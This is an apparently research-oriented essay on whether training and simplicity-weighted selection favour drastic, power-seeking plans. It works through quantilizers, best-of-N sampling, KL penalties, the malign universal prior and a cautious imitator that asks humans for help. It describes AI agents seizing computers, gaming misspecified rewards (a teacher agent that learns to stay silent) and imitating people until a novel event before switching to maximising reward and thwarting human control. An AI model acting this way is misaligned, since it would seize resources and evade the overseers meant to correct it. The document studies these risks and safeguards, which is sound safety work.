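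In one of the paper's experiments, a small artificial policy earned rewards for the quality of its actions. The reward ignored a second trait, which the researchers made more or less common among high-quality actions. As expected, the trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied poor ones, and the Price equation matched these changes very closely. The experiment measured how frequently the trait appeared. A drastic habit could spread the same way if it happened to accompany good work, even if it didn't help.

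One round of the simple version reweights plans in the same way as Bensinger's draw, and training repeats that step. If seizing succeeds 60 per cent of the time and renting 50 per cent, each round shifts the odds towards seizing by log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits. After 50 rounds the shift is 13 bits, which takes seizing from nine times rarer than renting to about 1,000 times more common.

This weakens an earlier objection to the view that plans would take as many resources as possible. Raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth about a hundredth of a bit in a single draw, but 13 bits over 1,000 rounds of selection. Enough training could therefore move a system far from a random draw and towards Turner's success maximiser. Real training takes smaller, noisier steps and may not be able to distinguish such similar success rates.

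Length still matters because training can only reinforce what the model tries. If a plan starts with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, a billion attempts have only about one chance in a million of producing it even once. The model tries short plans first, meaning plans to which it already assigns a high probability. Training then reinforces those plans according to how often they succeed.

### A head start can grow

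In the simple version of the Price equation, two equally successful plans keep the same ratio, but the usual training methods don't guarantee this. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which training can amplify whichever of two equally rewarded methods the model used more at the start.

A calculation with a standard method, called policy gradient, shows how. Suppose a model rents computers 20 per cent of the time, seizes them 5 per cent of the time and otherwise does something useless. Renting and seizing both earn a reward of 1, and the useless action earns 0. The method stores a score for each action and turns these scores into probabilities, which are proportional to the exponential of the scores. On average, a training step changes each action's score in proportion to

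p × (r − r̄),

where p is the action's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The advantage over the average is the same for renting and seizing, but renting has four times the probability, so its score rises four times as fast. By the time the useless action has fallen to 1 per cent, renting has risen to about 97 per cent and seizing has fallen to about 2 per cent. The ratio between them has grown from four to about 51, although neither was ever more successful than the other.

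This bears on the dispute over whether training is like a random draw. Drawing plans at random and rejecting the failures would have kept the ratio at four. If seizing had started at 20 per cent and renting at 5, training would have favoured seizing by just as much. The habits that a model picks up from human writing before reinforcement learning may matter more than a simple count of successful plans suggests. That is encouraging if those habits are mostly law-abiding, but it wouldn't help for long if seizing computers worked noticeably better than renting them, because the difference in success would build up over the rounds.

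### Varied training and general habits

Another pressure comes from the variety of training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, since nearly every training task is graded.

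A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each round in which a habit is useful makes it 0.02 bits more likely, and training lasts 500 rounds. If there is only one kind of task, a skill for that task and a general habit both gain 10 bits. If there are ten kinds in equal proportions, a skill that works on only one of them is useful in 50 rounds and gains 1 bit, while the general habit is useful in all 500 and still gains 10. A general habit that started 8 bits behind, or 256 times rarer, would stay that far behind with one kind of task. With ten kinds, it would end up 1 bit ahead, or twice as common.

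An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, finds a similar effect in a mathematical toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough extra variety in the training can make it dominant. In the calculation above, though, no amount of variety would help a habit that started more than 10 bits behind. The post presents the effect as a hypothesis, and toy models leave out most of what happens in a real network.

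This is the closest parallel in training to the idea that widely useful steps are simple. But a general habit has the advantage because training reinforces it more often, regardless of its description length. It could take thousands of bits to describe and still win out over a collection of short, specialised tricks.

General habits also need not be dangerous. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic works in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The reply is that most of the abstract reasoning people want from a model is just as general. Other examples are checking one's work and asking the owner before using a computer, provided graders reward asking or at least don't penalise the delay. If they check only the final result, asking takes time and earns no reward, and training on varied tasks could make the model ask less often everywhere.

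Another comment in the discussion adds *ease of learning* as a factor. The commenter thinks reward-seeking becomes the easiest thing for a model to learn if it transfers between tasks better than the model can learn the separate skills. Ease of learning is different from both length and frequency. A researcher could measure it by how many examples a network needs, or how much its parameters have to change, before it shows the behaviour reliably.

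A broad rule can have a shorter description than a narrow one because the narrow rule needs an extra condition. For example, "cut corners" is shorter than "cut corners, but only on tax questions". If that condition is also hard for a network to learn, training the network on bad behaviour in one area could produce bad behaviour in others. The same reasoning applies to good behaviour, since "use only what the owner allows" is shorter than the same rule with a list of exceptions for urgent projects. A preference for broad rules could therefore spread either misbehaviour or respect for ownership, depending on which the training examples contain.

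### A direct test with a language model

Language models could help to connect these measures, because a probability can be converted into a code length. A model writes a plan one token at a time, and the probability of the whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The code length is

length = −log₂ P(plan | prompt),

which is the sum of −log₂ of each token's probability. If a three-token plan has token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its length is 1 + 2 + 3, or 6 bits. A method called arithmetic coding can actually store the plan in at most about two bits more than this. Given the model and the prompt, the plan's conditional Kolmogorov complexity is therefore no greater than this length plus a constant. It may be much smaller, since a model can fail to notice a pattern.

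A test of matched plans could go like this:

1. Choose tasks in a simulated world where a program can check whether a plan works and whether it takes anything without permission.
2. For each task, write a drastic plan and a benign plan in enough detail for the simulation to run them. Keep the pairs that succeed about equally often.
3. Give a language model the same prompt and the same facts about the world for both plans, and record the two code lengths.
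4. Repeat this with other models and other wordings, to see whether the sign of the difference stays the same.

Wording is the hardest part to control. If style adds an average of a tenth of a bit per token to one of two 1,000-token plans, it creates a gap of 100 bits, which makes the other plan 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Researchers could reduce the problem by having the same person or program write both plans and by keeping the sentences identical except where the plans differ. They should also add up the probabilities of many wordings of the same plan. If a plan has 1,000 equally likely wordings, their combined probability is 1,000 times that of any one wording, which shortens the plan's description by about 10 bits.

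Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which makes the chatbots less likely to produce drastic plans, so those plans count as longer by this measure. A model without this training would be a better substitute for a general description language, although it would still reflect how often people write about break-ins and rentals.

Step 3 measures the length of particular plans, whereas Bensinger's claim is about total weight. To estimate total weight, researchers could draw many plans from the model, run them all and count how many of the successful ones are drastic. If drastic plans made up 1 per cent of the successes, about 300 successful plans would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This would take little compute for an easy task. For a task as hard as brain emulation, almost every plan would fail, and nobody could simulate the result. Researchers would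 instead have to test progressively harder tasks and see whether the share of successful plans that are drastic rose as success became rarer.

With the OLMo-3 checkpoints, researchers could measure the code lengths of matched plans before RLVR begins, and then see which plans the model chooses at the end. If length mattered most, the final model would prefer the plans that were shortest at the start, even when longer plans worked slightly better. It would choose the longer, better plans if success mattered most. Measuring the lengths at an earlier stage of training than the choices would also avoid circularity.

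## Sampling plans and keeping the best

A developer could turn Bensinger's random draw into a working method by drawing plans from some distribution, scoring them and carrying out one of the best. If drastic plans are rare in the distribution, mild selection should leave them fairly rare. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, made this idea precise with the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a *base distribution*, the distribution of plans before any selection. The base could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). With q = 1 the quantilizer draws from the whole base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

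### Taylor's bound

The fraction q is a share of the probability, not of the number of plans. Let P be the total probability of drastic plans under the base distribution.

1. Rank the plans by score and keep the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q.
2. Divide each of these probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1.
3. The drastic plans among them had a total base probability of at most P, because other drastic plans may have scored too low to make the cut.
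4. After the division, the probability of picking a drastic plan is therefore at most P/q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a proof that also covers a plan that straddles the cut-off. The bound holds however bad the score is, and it doesn't require knowing which plans are drastic.

If drastic plans have a total probability of 2⁻ᴸ and the quantilizer applies n bits of selection, so that q = 2⁻ⁿ, it chooses a drastic plan with probability at most 2^(n − L).

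| L | n | Highest possible chance of a drastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 25 | 20 | 1 in 32 |
| 18 | 20 | No limit, because the formula gives 4 |

In the last row, the quantilizer might never pick a drastic plan, or it might always pick one. It will always pick one if the drastic plans have the highest scores, because there are more than enough of them to fill the top fraction.

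L also has to cover all drastic plans together. If there are 1,000 and each takes 30 bits, their total weight is about 2⁻²⁰, and 20 bits of selection could make a drastic plan certain.

The bound also applies to success. If only 2⁻⁵⁰ of the base reaches the goal, a quantilizer with n = 20 succeeds at most about once in a billion (2³⁰) attempts. To succeed reliably it needs n = 50, and the bound then helps only if the drastic plans have a total weight well below 2⁻⁵⁰. If the score is simply whether a plan works, the quantilizer with n = 50 is identical to Bensinger's draw with the failures rejected. So for very hard goals, quantilizing a simplicity-weighted prior still leaves the original question of what share of successful plans is drastic.

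### Hidden costs and repeated choices

Taylor's result also limits average harm. If people doing a task cause $50 of accidental damage on average, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behaviour causes at most $5,000 on average. Carey shows that such a guarantee requires a limit on how much good the score leaves out. Suppose half of people's actions have hidden benefits worth $1 million and the other half have equal hidden costs. These average to zero, but a quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half. MIRI lists this as a known weakness, along with poor behaviour in repeated games.

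Repeated selection is a problem because its effects multiply. An agent that picks from the better half of its options uses only one bit of selection, but doing this 30 times can make a particular sequence of choices 2³⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes. Each trade is ordinary, but together the trades could encode a dangerous AI. Selecting once from complete sequences, rather than at each step, preserves the bound.

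### Taking the best of N

The easiest way to build something like a quantilizer is to draw N plans and carry out the one with the highest score. *It does leave one question*, a forum comment, recommends this as a simpler method that works almost as well, provided the plans come from a model the developers think is safe.

This method can return a drastic plan only if at least one of the N plans is drastic. The probability of that is

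1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, which is at most N × P.

So N does the same job as 1/q. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each result. If no two plans have the same score, the method returns plan y with probability

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ,

where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. All N draws must score no higher than y, but they must not all score lower. It follows that no plan becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base.

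With N = 2²⁰, or about a million, and L = 30, the chance of a drastic plan is again at most about 1 in 1,000. With L = 18, a sample contains four drastic plans on average and has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. If drastic plans score highest, the method returns one whenever the sample contains one, while a quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰ always returns one. The best of N plans is slightly less predictable because about 37 per cent of samples this large contain nothing from the top millionth or so of the base.

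Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of plans to draw. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that the method therefore requires too much computation to compete with training a larger model. Beirami and colleagues report that a language model can get very good results with N below 1,000, which is less than ten bits of selection. At that level, the chance of selecting one of a set of plans with a total probability of one in a million would stay below one in 1,000. Fifty bits would take about 10¹⁵ draws. The number of draws required therefore gives some protection, but only while the system works by sampling. A system that can construct high-scoring plans directly, as a chess program finds strong moves, can apply far more selection than would be feasible by sampling.

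### When the score is wrong

Drawing more plans can make results worse even if none of them is drastic. Suppose one plan in 100 is good and one in 100,000 is useless but gets the top score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. The rest are mediocre.

| Plans drawn | Chance of returning a good plan | Chance of returning the useless one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 63% |
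| 1,000,000 | Below 0.01% | Above 99.9% |

Experiments show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a language model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers, N, grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. It also gives a method for finding the turning point using examples whose true quality is known.

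That works for mathematics problems because a developer can safely collect wrong answers. It would be much harder for takeover plans, since the examples have to show both how drastic plans score and what they really do, and even one such plan carried out in the real world could do unacceptable harm. Taylor's bound doesn't need these examples, but it needs a trustworthy figure for P.

### An optimiser limited to n bits

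One argument against quantilizers is that they are no safer than a perfect optimiser with a short output. It relies on the result that a quantilizer with a simplicity-weighted base and q set to 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring plan it can write in n bits.

*The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimiser.* Let p be the best plan of at most n bits. Its weight is at least 2⁻ⁿ, so plans that score at least as well as p make up at least 2⁻ⁿ of the base. The quantilizer picks only from the best 2⁻ⁿ, so it never does worse than p.

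*The optimiser does about as well as the quantilizer.* A short program can use a pseudo-random number generator to list plans, with each plan appearing as often as its weight implies. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction, and the chance that none of the first 10 × 2ⁿ entries does is about 1 in 22,000. So one of those entries, number m, is almost certainly in the top fraction, and "carry out entry number m" describes it. Writing m takes about n + 3.3 bits. The 3.3 bits, the list-making program and a marker for where the number ends add up to a roughly constant c. An optimiser allowed n + c bits will find this plan or a better one.

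The argument is that quantilizers fail as a safety measure, since limiting an AI's output had already seemed inadequate to MIRI researchers. Even 20 bits of output can select one of a million existing programs to run.

The proof correctly compares the scores that each method is guaranteed to reach, but its conclusion about safety depends on the constant c. Suppose c is 200 bits. To match a quantilizer with n = 20, the optimiser may need 220 bits of output, enough to write a drastic plan of 100 bits. The quantilizer would pick that plan with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The two methods are therefore close in risk only when n is large compared with c. The objection is strong for a goal that needs thousands of bits of selection, where a few hundred more hardly matter, but the quantilizer could be much safer for an easy goal.

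### Where the base comes from

The most important reply is that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base, and the base doesn't have to consist of short programs. For example, if a humanoid robot has to make coffee and the base consists of random motor commands, nearly every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor. If making coffee takes 500 bits of correct movements, q has to be about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and no feasible amount of sampling would find a success.

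Drastic plans are also extremely rare among random movements, but they may not be rare among the movements that achieve a harder goal. The most likely of those may be to walk to a computer and type in a short program that does the rest. The length of the program then matters again, even though the base was never weighted by simplicity. Choosing uniformly between outcomes instead of movements doesn't solve the problem either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules that favour power under most goals.

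Suppose that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts would always succeed, and an accident that happened in one human attempt in 10,000 would happen at most four times in 10,000. The previous argument still applies in a sense, since this machine resembles an optimiser that outputs two bits, but here the two bits only choose among things a person might have done.

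A base distribution of human actions may also make a quantilizer less likely to hand its task to a maximiser. An agent that seeks only a good enough result might build a maximiser, because maximising is an effective way to get good enough results. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will tend not to do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. It then asks where a trusted heap would come from. The obvious candidate is a language model trained on human writing, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting one to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. However, heavier selection favours answers that are less typical of people. The model might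 play a scientist more brilliant than any who has lived, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Both are rare in human writing, but a goal that no person has reached may require enough selection to produce either. A commenter on the post considers this trade-off less important than the risk that the training data are unsafe.

Carey tested human bases in three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but earned points for moving right, and a maximiser parked the car on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human attempts did better than maximisers at the real task in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a game with a hopping robot, when they copied the top 1 per cent of attempts, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. This is modest evidence that a human base limits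 the damage from a bad score. Most of the benefit in these games came from imitating people, and selecting the highest-scoring attempts added little.

### Agents inside the universal prior

A human base requires a prediction of what people would do, and the ideal predictor in theory uses short programs. The *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, is a simplicity-weighted prior over programs that output data. To predict what comes next, it discards the programs that don't match the data so far and weighs the predictions of the rest. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior is *malign*, because some of its short programs contain agents who would try to influence its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument:

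1. A short program can simulate an entire universe, since the prior ignores running time.
2. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes.
3. The agents realise that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior, and that part of their own universe, such as one cell read at regular intervals, serves as a program's output.
4. They take control of that output and use it to predict the other world's data correctly, which keeps their program in the running.
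5. When an important decision comes up, they change the prediction to suit themselves.

Xu illustrates the program lengths with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way to read the output might take 16 bytes, though Xu allows for 10 to 1,000. The data showing that someone is about to make an important decision with the prior would contain perhaps a million bytes, and every surviving program has to account for them. The description of the simulated universe would be very short compared with that data.

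The agents also gain by being selective. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one in 1,000 decisions, and all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because only those universes use a description language that favours the agents. Concentrating on the remaining cases would multiply the agents' weight there by 10⁹ to 10¹², an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. An honest program doesn't get this advantage, and it must specify which place in our universe the data come from.

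One objection is that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one which is always honest. Xu replies that the program doesn't have to contain the plan to cheat, since the agents work it out for themselves. Another objection is that agents with different aims would cancel each other out, but they might not if the simplest universe has most of the weight.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more serious difficulty. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so agents in a simulated universe could influence it but couldn't simulate anyone using it. They could simulate people using a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence that, because a practical predictor would favour fast programs and a program that has to simulate a whole universe first is extremely slow. A commenter answers that rough knowledge may be enough, since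 one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without simulating the government. This is a good answer to the problem of studying the prior, but it doesn't give slow programs any more weight in a fast predictor. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, a universe that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps has a penalty of 100 bits, more than the 30 or 40 that Xu's agents gain by being selective.

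A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the threat extends to any powerful AI that favours simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations and can reason about what other universes contain. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* also drops the universal prior. It describes an AI that concludes it is probably in a simulation and then predicts whatever the simulators would show it. As a remedy, it proposes weighting each possibility by how much the decision would affect if that possibility were true. A choice made in the real world may affect whole galaxies, while the same choice in a simulation that takes little compute affects almost nothing.

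*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from an inhabited planet rather than, say, the inside of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify this. Agents who care only about decision-makers get much of that information without the extra bits. But their universe must also be simple, produce life early and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants must care about other universes. Their program also loses weight whenever they are expected to interfere but don't. The post's guess is that the prior is probably not malign in practice, which seems reasonable given how many conditions have to hold.

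Even if the argument is right, it is about short *predictors* and doesn't show that short plans are drastic. It would matter for plans indirectly, because a corrupted predictor could give a drastic plan a falsely high score. It could also make a drastic action look like normal human behaviour, which would raise P just when the decision was important. Taylor's bound protects against the false score but not the corrupted base.

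### Charging more for each bit

If a simplicity-weighted prior contains too many dangerous programs, one proposed remedy is to penalise length more steeply. Suppose a dangerous predictor consists of a faithful model of the world plus a goal of its own, and the goal adds only one bit. The usual prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so the dangerous predictor has a third of the combined weight of the two. If each extra bit divided the weight by 1,000, the dangerous predictor's share would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

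This works only if the safe program is the shorter one. Recall the example of one drastic plan of 100 bits and 1,000 benign plans of 105 bits, all successful:

| Each extra bit divides the weight by | Drastic share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 8 | 97% |

A steeper penalty on length reduces the influence of large numbers of longer plans, until only the shortest plan matters. This would make the draw much safer if the shortest plan is benign, but more dangerous if it is power-seeking. So a developer would have to know which kind of plan is shortest before choosing the penalty.

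The result also depends on arbitrary details of the language. Suppose a program gains one extra bit that has no effect. There are now two versions of it, and under the usual prior each has half the original weight, so the total stays the same. If each bit instead divides the weight by 4, the two versions together have only half the original weight. Ten such bits would reduce the total by a factor of about 1,000.

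In a system meant to warn people about risky plans, steeper penalties can also hide real doubt. Suppose a 100-bit model of the world predicts that a plan is safe, a 104-bit model predicts disaster, and both fit all the evidence. The usual prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit, gives disaster a probability of about 6 per cent. Dividing the weight by 4 for each bit lowers this to 0.4 per cent, and dividing by 8 lowers it to 0.02 per cent. A warning system set to respond at 1 per cent would flag the plan under the usual prior but let it through under either steeper penalty.

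## Keeping an agent close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models commonly use a softer version of the quantilizer's limit. They train a model to imitate human writing and then train it for reward, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation. The aim is the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(agent‖base),

where the base is the imitating model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the KL divergence, divide the agent's probability for a sequence of actions by the base's probability for it, take the logarithm, and average over the sequences the agent produces. An agent that always gives an answer the base would give one time in 1,024 has a KL divergence of 10 bits. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this rule multiplies each of the base's probabilities by an exponential of the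 reward and then rescales them.

The reward is usually a learned estimate of what people want, and it contains mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the agent near the kind of behaviour on which the estimate was trained, where the mistakes should be small. It also limits disasters. If the KL divergence is at most b bits and the base gives a disaster a probability of P, the agent's probability of causing it is at most

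(b + 1) ÷ log₂(1/P).

With b = 10 and P = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is about 1 per cent. A quantilizer with 10 bits of selection would do far better, at 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, because it limits each plan separately. A KL limit applies only to the average, so the agent can depart from the base by 1,000 bits if it does so one time in 100. But if the base gives the disaster a probability of exactly zero, an agent with any finite KL divergence must also give it a probability of zero.

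This protection comes from the base, which only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose people never seize computers but the base gives seizing them a probability of 1 per cent. The base is still an excellent copy of people, with KL(people‖base) below 0.02 bits. If an agent is identical to the base, KL(agent‖base) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes seizes computers, which people never do.

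### A switch that waits for something new

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this gap can matter a great deal even when the imitator is ideal. Their imitator predicts what the trusted people would do using the universal prior, which favors short programs. An agent then takes over from them, with a goal U that scores its whole history between 0 and 1.

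Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, such as the agent being about to send an email to the White House. The theorem is that for any target score v below the best achievable, some policy scores above v and satisfies

KL(policy‖imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits.

The constant d covers the code for a search, belief updates and a few "if" instructions. The number u is v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The search needs u as a stopping rule because it can compute only the product of a policy's score and that probability.

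Call the right-hand side Δ. The proof constructs programs that behave like people until E happens:

1. Take any program s that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program, s′, that does the same as s until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it.
2. The program s′ is at most Δ bits longer than s, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights.
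4. This holds for every s. When E happens, the switching programs together therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.
5. From then on, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio never exceeds Δ, and neither does the KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues print the bound with Δ divided by log 2, which gives Δ bits if the logarithm is base 2. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 1.44Δ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the proof gives 0.69Δ nats. The printed bound still holds, but it is about twice as large as it needs to be.

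The Δ bits count against the agent's limit only once. If Δ is 60, an agent with a lifetime limit of 60 bits can imitate people until E happens, which uses none of the limit, then maximise its reward for the rest of its life, whether that is a thousand steps or a billion. The imitator has no data on what people do after E, so it correctly assigns a small probability to a change in their behaviour, but the agent can make that change with certainty.

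The theorem shows that a limit above Δ permits a near-optimal policy, but it doesn't show that a limit below Δ is safe, because the switch could require less than the bound.

### Why more data helps so little

A larger record of human behaviour does not fix this, because the proof works for a record of any length, as long as something new can still happen. More data only uses up the simplest new events, which makes K(E) larger. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in your last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. They add that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

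Even the arrival of a particular time step counts as a new event. It takes about 30 bits to pick out one step in a billion and about 40 to pick out one in a trillion, so a thousand times more data raises K(E) by only about 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, because some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. But an agent that will never reach step 10¹⁰⁰ can't use it as a signal, so 10 bits per thousandfold increase is a better guide for a realistic lifetime.

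They also write that K(E) is the only thing that changes with more training. But u also depends on the history, though this need not add many bits. Suppose the imitator gave the history a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Stating the exponent takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. About seven more bits bring v within 1 per cent of the best score. A history a thousand times longer would again add only about 10 bits.

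### Where short descriptions come in

The theorem requires a near-optimal policy with a short description. As in the planner bound, such a policy can be built from a very short goal, "add up the rewards", and an unlimited search that uses the imitator's own predictions as its model of the world.

The proof is about near-optimal policies. To conclude that these policies are drastic, Cohen and colleagues assume a setting where the agent could thwart human control and permanently set its own reward to the maximum, and could not get close to the maximum any other way. If a benign policy could score just as well, the theorem would still guarantee a near-optimal policy close to the imitation, but that policy might be the benign one.

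Drastic policies also don't have to be shorter than benign ones. Suppose switching to a benign policy takes 50 bits, switching to a drastic one takes 60, and the KL limit is 70. Both fit within the limit, so the agent takes whichever earns more reward. In a simplicity-weighted draw, the ten-bit difference would favour the benign policy by a factor of 1,024. Under a KL limit, the difference matters only if the limit falls between the two values. So for the result to hold, drastic policies only have to be short enough to fit within the limit.

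Like the planner bound, this result depends on ignoring running time. An imitator that considered only fast programs would leave out the search inside s′, so the theorem is a warning about ideal imitators and doesn't give a figure for any real one.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the base for the teacher. A small model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

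With a fixed penalty per token, the agent either found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or learned nothing because the penalty was too strong. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats (29 bits) and four with 10 nats (14 bits), but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying well-optimised agents, but it makes the 10-nat results look more consistent than they were.

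The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Empty replies take very few tokens, so the agents could collect many of these half-points in one conversation. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. The first few empty replies used most of the nats, and later ones used almost none. The agents with 10 nats did not have enough to make every reply empty, but they used almost their whole budget trying.

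GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first agent won, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

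More freedom to pursue the reward therefore made the teacher worse and simpler. When the conversation was twice as long but the budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A developer who looks only at the average KL divergence per token would see it fall while the behaviour stayed as odd or became odder.

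Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents moved further from human behavior than from the base model's. A pattern that adds 10 nats of divergence from the base model has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under that model. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Their guess about the training data seems right, but they did not measure it.

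The experiment does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple, which is the step that matters most for drastic plans, and Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified it. Silence probably does earn close to the maximum reward, but that is not why it is simple. The experiment shows that a trained agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow, while departing little from the imitator's predictions. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and language models tend to continue any pattern that has already repeated several times, which could explain why silence requires so little departure without the theorem. A stronger test would reward a simple behaviour and an intricate one equally, make both equally rare among people, and measure which one requires the smaller departure from the imitator.

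### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy replaces the base with a more cautious imitator, an earlier design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Instead of averaging its models' predictions, as an ordinary Bayesian imitator does, it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

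Suppose there are two plausible models of the people:

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computers | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Wait | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Seize computers | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

If the models have equal weight, their average gives seizing a probability of 2.5 per cent, and an agent could raise that to certainty with a budget of about 5 bits. No finite budget is enough if the base is the cautious imitator.

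A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above it. The guarantee assumes that the true model of the people is among those the imitator considers. If α is less than δ times that model's prior weight, the true model stays in the plausible set for ever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The cautious imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, so

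KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖people).

Any agent that stays within 20 bits of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 20 bits of the real people. Switching programs no longer help the agent, because they can lower the minimum but can't raise it. This part of the result doesn't depend on whether drastic plans are short.

The description length of the true model also affects the limit on how often the imitator asks for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, has a finite limit, so requests must become rare. But the limit grows with 1/α³. If the true model of the people takes 100 bits and δ is 1 per cent, the limit is more than 10¹²⁷ for each available action, which is too large to be reassuring in practice. The real number of requests may be far smaller. In a toy example, an imitator learned to choose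 restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million possible models of the employee it was copying. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

The other drawbacks are harder to avoid. No set of programs is likely to contain an exact model of a real person. Someone has to be available to answer the imitator's questions, and if the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator does nothing except ask. The remedy also gives little protection against things people do rarely. If people take an action one time in a million, an agent can take it every time while diverging from the imitation by only about 20 bits.

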